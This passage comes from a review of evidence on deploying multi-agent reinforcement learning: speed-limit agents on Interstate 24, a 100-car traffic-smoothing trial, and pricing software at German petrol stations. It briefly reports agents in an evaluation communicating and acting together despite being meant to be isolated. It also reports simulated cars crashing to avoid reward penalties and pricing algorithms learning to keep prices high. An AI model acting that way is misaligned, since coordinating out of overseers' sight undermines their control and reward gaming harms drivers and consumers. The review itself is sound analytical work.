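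Disturbances can exceed their assumed limits just as easily. If a smoothed policy is guaranteed to tolerate an error of up to 2.6 cars, that guarantee doesn't apply when a broken detector reports 0 cars instead of 12.

Partners are a further source of trouble. The table shows which guarantees remain valid if a partner keeps learning or a new one arrives:

| Guarantee | Partner that is still learning | New partner |
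|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | Lost, unless the partner's updates follow the same constrained method | Lost |
| Central shield | Kept if the shield controls the partner's actions | Lost, unless the shield controls the newcomer or the model allows for its actions |
| Own shield, safe against any teammate | Kept | Kept if the newcomer can do only what the model includes |
| Own shield that relies on a contract | Kept while the partner meets its obligation | Kept only if the newcomer accepts and meets the obligation |
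| Barrier function | Kept if the partner's actions satisfy the shared condition | Lost if the newcomer does not cooperate and the condition assumed it would |
| Smoothed decision | Kept for the same observation, but the action may now be a bad one | The same |
| Model check of fixed policies | Lost until someone repeats the check | Lost until someone repeats the check |
| Model check of the worst possible partner | Kept | Kept within the model |

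Shields therefore still work however often partners change their policies, as long as the partners' actions stay within agreed bounds. Such changes undermine most convergence proofs. Two companies could use shields to run robots in the same warehouse without showing each other their policies. Protecting against every possible partner is safer still, but it can prevent agents from doing their task, as with the two robots that are never allowed to enter the doorway.

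One reply to these objections is that a conditional guarantee is still useful if someone can monitor its conditions. Contracts suit this approach well. Adalat and colleagues turn each obligation into a small monitor that detects when an agent has irreversibly violated it. Some assumptions about the model are also easy to check. A car that brakes at half the expected rate shows at once that the model is wrong, and the other cars can leave more space. Disturbance limits are harder to monitor, because an agent needs a second sensor to discover that a reading is false. An average cost limit is the hardest to monitor, since detecting a rare disaster may take thousands of episodes.

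An alarm also has to come early enough to act on. In one test environment that Adalat and colleagues use, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through, and the safety rule is that the runner must always be able to get back. If an agent steps off its plate while the runner is beyond the door, the monitor detects the broken obligation only after the way back has closed. Similarly, a city could have its traffic lights switch to a fixed timetable after an alarm, but it would first need to check that the timetable can clear the queues that may have built up by then.

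## What has been seen when learned agents left the simulator?

A proof about a team of agents applies inside a model, and most of the tests described so far took place in simulators, including the "real-world" tasks that Li and colleagues used to study robustness. Evidence from actual roads and markets is harder to obtain, and its value depends largely on what researchers could compare the agents with. Three cases show how much the designs differ:

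| Case | Learned agents | Trained together? | Period | Comparison | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits on a Tennessee motorway | 67 | Yes | Day and night from March 2024 | An older program running alongside | Fixed rules that correct the agents' choices |
| Traffic-smoothing cars on the same road | Up to 100 | No | Three mornings in November 2022 | Traffic nearer to and further from the cars | A driver in every car |
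| Pricing software at German petrol stations | About a fifth of stations, by inference | Unknown | From 2017 | Stations without signs of the software | Most users of such software let it run unattended, according to its developers |

### From simulator to road

*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the "sim-to-real gap", the differences between simulation and reality that can make a policy behave unexpectedly. Simulated drivers may brake too gently, or a simulated detector may report instantly when a real one takes a minute. In a team these errors can compound, because each agent learned alongside partners that were also responding to a slightly inaccurate simulation.

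Domain randomisation is a common remedy. The designer varies the simulator's settings from episode to episode and looks for a policy that does well on average:

max_π E_{ξ∼Ξ} [ J(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ is one set of settings, such as how hard drivers brake and how late detectors report, Ξ is the distribution from which training draws the settings, and J is the expected return. If training covers reporting delays from 0 to 90 seconds, a real delay of 40 seconds falls within the range the agents trained on. Domain randomisation averages over settings, whereas the robust training described earlier takes the minimum, so agents trained with domain randomisation may still do badly in a rare setting. Domain randomisation also doesn't prepare agents for effects that the designer didn't think to vary.

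A related method adds noise during training. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises two experiments on a scaled-down test road. In the first, a policy trained with noise in its observations and actions cut travel time at a roundabout by 5% compared with one trained without noise. In the second, training against an adversary worked better than training with random noise.

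A simulator that tracks a system closely can still be a poor guide to decisions. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Digital Twins for Multi-Agent Systems*, used simplified models to choose changes meant to make the oscillators in a simulated network move in step. Choosing the change whose effects the model tracked most accurately gave a result 0.173 below the best available, while choosing at random fell short by 0.090. Choosing the change with the best predicted result fell short by 0.019. A city should therefore check whether its simulator ranks control policies correctly and reproduces traffic counts.

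### Speed limits on Interstate 24

Learned agents set the speed limits on 67 overhead signs, about half a mile apart, along 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment…*). Every 30 seconds, each sign's agent picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour, so that drivers slow down gradually before they reach a queue. The agents made about 34 million decisions in their first six months.

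Eight agents trained together using MAPPO and learned one shared policy on a simulated seven-mile stretch of road. The researchers tried that policy on 34 simulated signs before copying it to the 67 real ones. Each agent observes traffic at two nearby sensors and the speed limit set at the next sign down the road, so its task changes little when the line of signs gets longer. As an earlier section explained, a policy should carry over to a larger team in cases like this.

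Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared observations from ten simulated runs with observations from rush hour on ten real days, and found that the simulated and real data differed more from each other than either set varied internally. The real data also shifted from day to day, which is a reason to monitor for change after deployment. The researchers call the policy robust to this mismatch because it mostly ran without correction. This is weak evidence, because the corrections enforce rules about what a sign may show and do not measure whether traffic flows better.

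Those rules act before a limit appears on a sign. One removes any choice that is more than 10 mph above the limit on the next sign. Others keep the limit close to the actual traffic speed, cap it at the local maximum, and remove a single high limit between two lower ones. The traffic centre's software then checks the result again. According to the abstract, the learned policy operates "up to 98% of the time", but the full figures vary:

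| Share of decisions that the later rules left unchanged | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs, all day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| The same signs, rush hour | 93.0% | 86.5% |

The rush-hour figures are the most informative, because the right limit on a quiet road is usually 70 mph. In all the figures, a choice counts as the agents' own even if the 10 mph rule had already removed some of the alternatives. The deployment therefore cannot show how the agents would behave without the rules.

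Zhang and colleagues compared the learned system with the older rule-based program on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Both programs received the same sensor data, but only the learned one controlled the signs. The researchers traced virtual cars through traffic speeds from roadside cameras and checked whether a sign showed 30 mph before a car had to slow below that speed. The learned system gave this warning in 88.6% of cases and the old program in 74.4%. About 1.6% of the learned system's warnings were false, compared with 1.7% of the old program's. This is good evidence that the learned system was better at warning of slow traffic, but weaker evidence about safety, because drivers never saw the old program's limits and so could not react to them.

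The learned system's measured success rate also depended on which sensors were used to judge it. The rate was 88.6% with separate cameras, but 98.0% with the same radar sensors that supplied the system's observations. An operator without the cameras would have seen only the higher figure.

The agents also responded to unexpected jams in less than a minute on average, while the old program took 2.15 minutes and staff took more than nine minutes to log a report. Some staff now look for an incident when the signs change in an unusual way.

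The evidence on crashes is much less clear. The signs came into use in June 2023, and the researchers compared the following year with the year before:

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| When signs showed a reduced limit, or would have | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| When signs showed the maximum, or would have | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total of these two rows | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier incident | 7.2 | 3.6 |

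The abstract reports a 26% lower crash rate, which appears to be the sum of the 14% fall in the first row and the 12% rise in the second. The total hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. For the year before, the researchers had to work out when the signs would have shown a reduced limit, so some of the difference between the rows may come from how they sorted the crashes.

The first row amounts to about 221 crashes in one year and 190 in the next, a difference that chance could easily produce. Secondary crashes fell from about 86 to 43, which is harder to attribute to chance, but the table has no similar road without the signs for comparison. The learned agents also controlled the signs for only about three and a half months of the second year, because the old program ran them until March 2024. The crash figures, which Zhang and colleagues call preliminary, are therefore some evidence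 about variable speed limits but very little about the learned agents.

### The 100-car trial

In November 2022, researchers used 100 cars on the same road to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which traffic repeatedly brakes and speeds up for no obvious reason. Jang and colleagues trained a single car with PPO, the single-agent method on which MAPPO is based, and the researchers copied its policy to the whole fleet, so the trial did not test jointly trained agents. In the simulator, the car drove behind a replay of a real drive, with 24 simulated human drivers behind it. On the road, the cars did not communicate with each other, but a central server sent them target speeds. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers related controllers, lists multi-agent training as future work that might help such cars cope with each other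 and cooperate.

In simulation, early versions of the reward led cars to crash to avoid penalties and to leave huge gaps to save fuel. On the road, every car had a human driver. The policy could change only the speed and gap settings of the car's cruise control, which kept its normal safety functions.

Jang and colleagues published a log of the week:

| Day | Main fleet | Problems |
|---|---|---|
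| Monday | Over 80 cars on ordinary cruise control | Faults in a five-car test of the learned controller |
| Tuesday | No cars, because of bad weather | None listed |
| Wednesday | Over 80 cars on the learned controller | Server offline for about ten minutes; some eastbound positions identified as westbound |
| Thursday | Over 80 cars on the learned controller | Server slow or unresponsive |
| Friday | 100 cars on the learned controller | None listed |

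The full fleet therefore ran the learned controller without a listed fault on one morning.

The researchers analysed other vehicles by their distance behind the nearest controlled car, because they could not know how traffic would have behaved without the controlled cars and conditions differed too much between days for a simple comparison. Vehicles close behind a controlled car had steadier speeds and burned less fuel at any given moment. On Friday, a measure of the spread in speed and acceleration in slower traffic was 10.23 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 metres.

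These results fit the idea that the cars smoothed traffic, but they don't establish it. Vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly, and a slower vehicle can burn less fuel per second without burning less per mile. The paper's estimate of a 9% energy saving comes from simulation.

An experiment that switched the control on and off gives clearer evidence. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes how one automated car drove with 20 others on a circular track. The automated car smoothed out a stop-and-go wave, and the wave returned when the car went back to human driving. Fuel use fell by 43% and heavy braking by 98%. But engineers had written the car's controller by hand, and a circular track is much simpler than a motorway. The experiment supports the idea that a few cars can smooth traffic more than it supports learned control.

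Most physical multi-robot tests so far have been demonstrations. In two examples from earlier sections, drones swapped positions without colliding, and a hostile robot misled a real swarm. Both show that learned behaviour can carry over from simulation to hardware, but neither is comparable to months of routine service.

### Pricing algorithms

Pricing software can work as its owners intend and still harm people outside the system. Suppose two petrol stations each earn €1,000 a day at a high price and €600 at a low one, and a station that undercuts the other earns €1,600 a day until its rival reacts. If the rival reacts after a day, undercutting gains €600, which a price war of a day and a half cancels. If the rival reacts after an hour, the gain is €25, which a price war of an hour and a half cancels. Fast, automatic reactions therefore make high prices easier to sustain, even if the stations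 never communicate.

In simulations, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high by punishing price cuts for a limited time. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, cite Calvano and colleagues (2020) among the studies that found this. Clark and Ershov also note later work showing that other algorithms, or other combinations of them, can make competition stronger, and that the outcome may depend on how the algorithms learn. They see no consensus in theory on whether coordination will emerge.

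Evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations used it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. They looked at four signs:

- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how fast it responded to competitors
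- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

A station counted as a user of the software if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, and most of the changes occurred in the summer of 2017, which fits the timing of the software's arrival.

Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. Assad's co-authors Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. Margins did not rise if only some stations adopted, or if a station had no local competitor. An earlier working paper by Assad estimated the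 average increase at 9%, and the increase in two-station markets where both adopted at 28%. The pattern was the same in both versions, but the size of the estimates clearly depends on the analysis.

The pattern across markets is the best evidence that the software weakened competition. If the software had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. However, a brand may change its pricing strategy when it introduces new software, and the study cannot fully separate the two effects. Clark and Ershov also report that stations in markets where every station had adopted the software became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately. Part of this finding is built into the method, because a faster response to competitors was one of the signs of adoption. They found no similar change after price increases, which is more informative.

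Nobody outside the companies knows which algorithms the stations ran, or whether competing stations bought the same product. The study is therefore good evidence that prices can rise after competitors automate, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused the rise. Drivers paid more either way, and no measure based on the sellers' returns would show that as a failure. Clark and Ershov point out that most competition laws do not forbid coordination that develops without communication. One remedy they discuss is for regulators to test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before sellers use them, and check whether they punish price cuts.

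### Agents built on language models

A meeting in Singapore in May 2026 produced a set of AI safety research priorities, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of its ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents is stability when several agents interact. The contributors consider practice in this area less mature than for some of the other principles, and think techniques from multi-agent learning have yet to be adapted for frontier systems (the most capable general-purpose models). They call for adversarial tests of several agents working together and for monitoring groups of agents after deployment.

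Field results for jointly trained controllers provide little evidence about groups of language-model agents, because developers often assemble these groups from models that never trained together. Research on agents working with unfamiliar partners may be more relevant. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had communicated and acted together even though they were supposed to be isolated. This is evidence about collective behaviour, but not about joint training.

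### What only field evidence can show

Field trials expose problems that nobody knew to simulate. In the 100-car trial, an early version of the software inferred each car's direction from whether its latitude was increasing. When a car stood still in a jam, small errors in its satellite position could make it seem to be travelling the wrong way. The server's slow responses, though unrelated to the learned policy, also affected what information the cars received. On Interstate 24, some signs had lower maximum limits than others, which violated the training assumption that all agents were alike.

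Real use also shows how people respond to the agents, as when the traffic staff began using the speed signs to find incidents. It can reveal harm to outsiders that the agents' reward does not measure, such as higher petrol prices.

A real-world trial covers only the conditions that happen to occur, and researchers usually can't repeat those conditions with a different controller. Safeguards also limit what they can learn, since a responsible operator will not switch them off to see what the agents would do.

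Selective reporting makes systems look better than they are. Suppose 20 cities each try a controller that has no effect. By chance, delays will fall in about half of them. If only those cities publish, readers will find about ten successes and no failures. Companies that report a failed pilot could lose customers, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Selective reporting can also happen within a paper, when the abstract gives only the most favourable figure.

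In both motorway cases, the people who built the system also evaluated it, but they published material that lets others check some of their work. Jang and colleagues listed their faults day by day, and Zhang and colleagues released the deployed program with data from one typical morning rush hour. Outsiders can use these data to reproduce the agents' decisions, but they would need months of records to look for rare failures.
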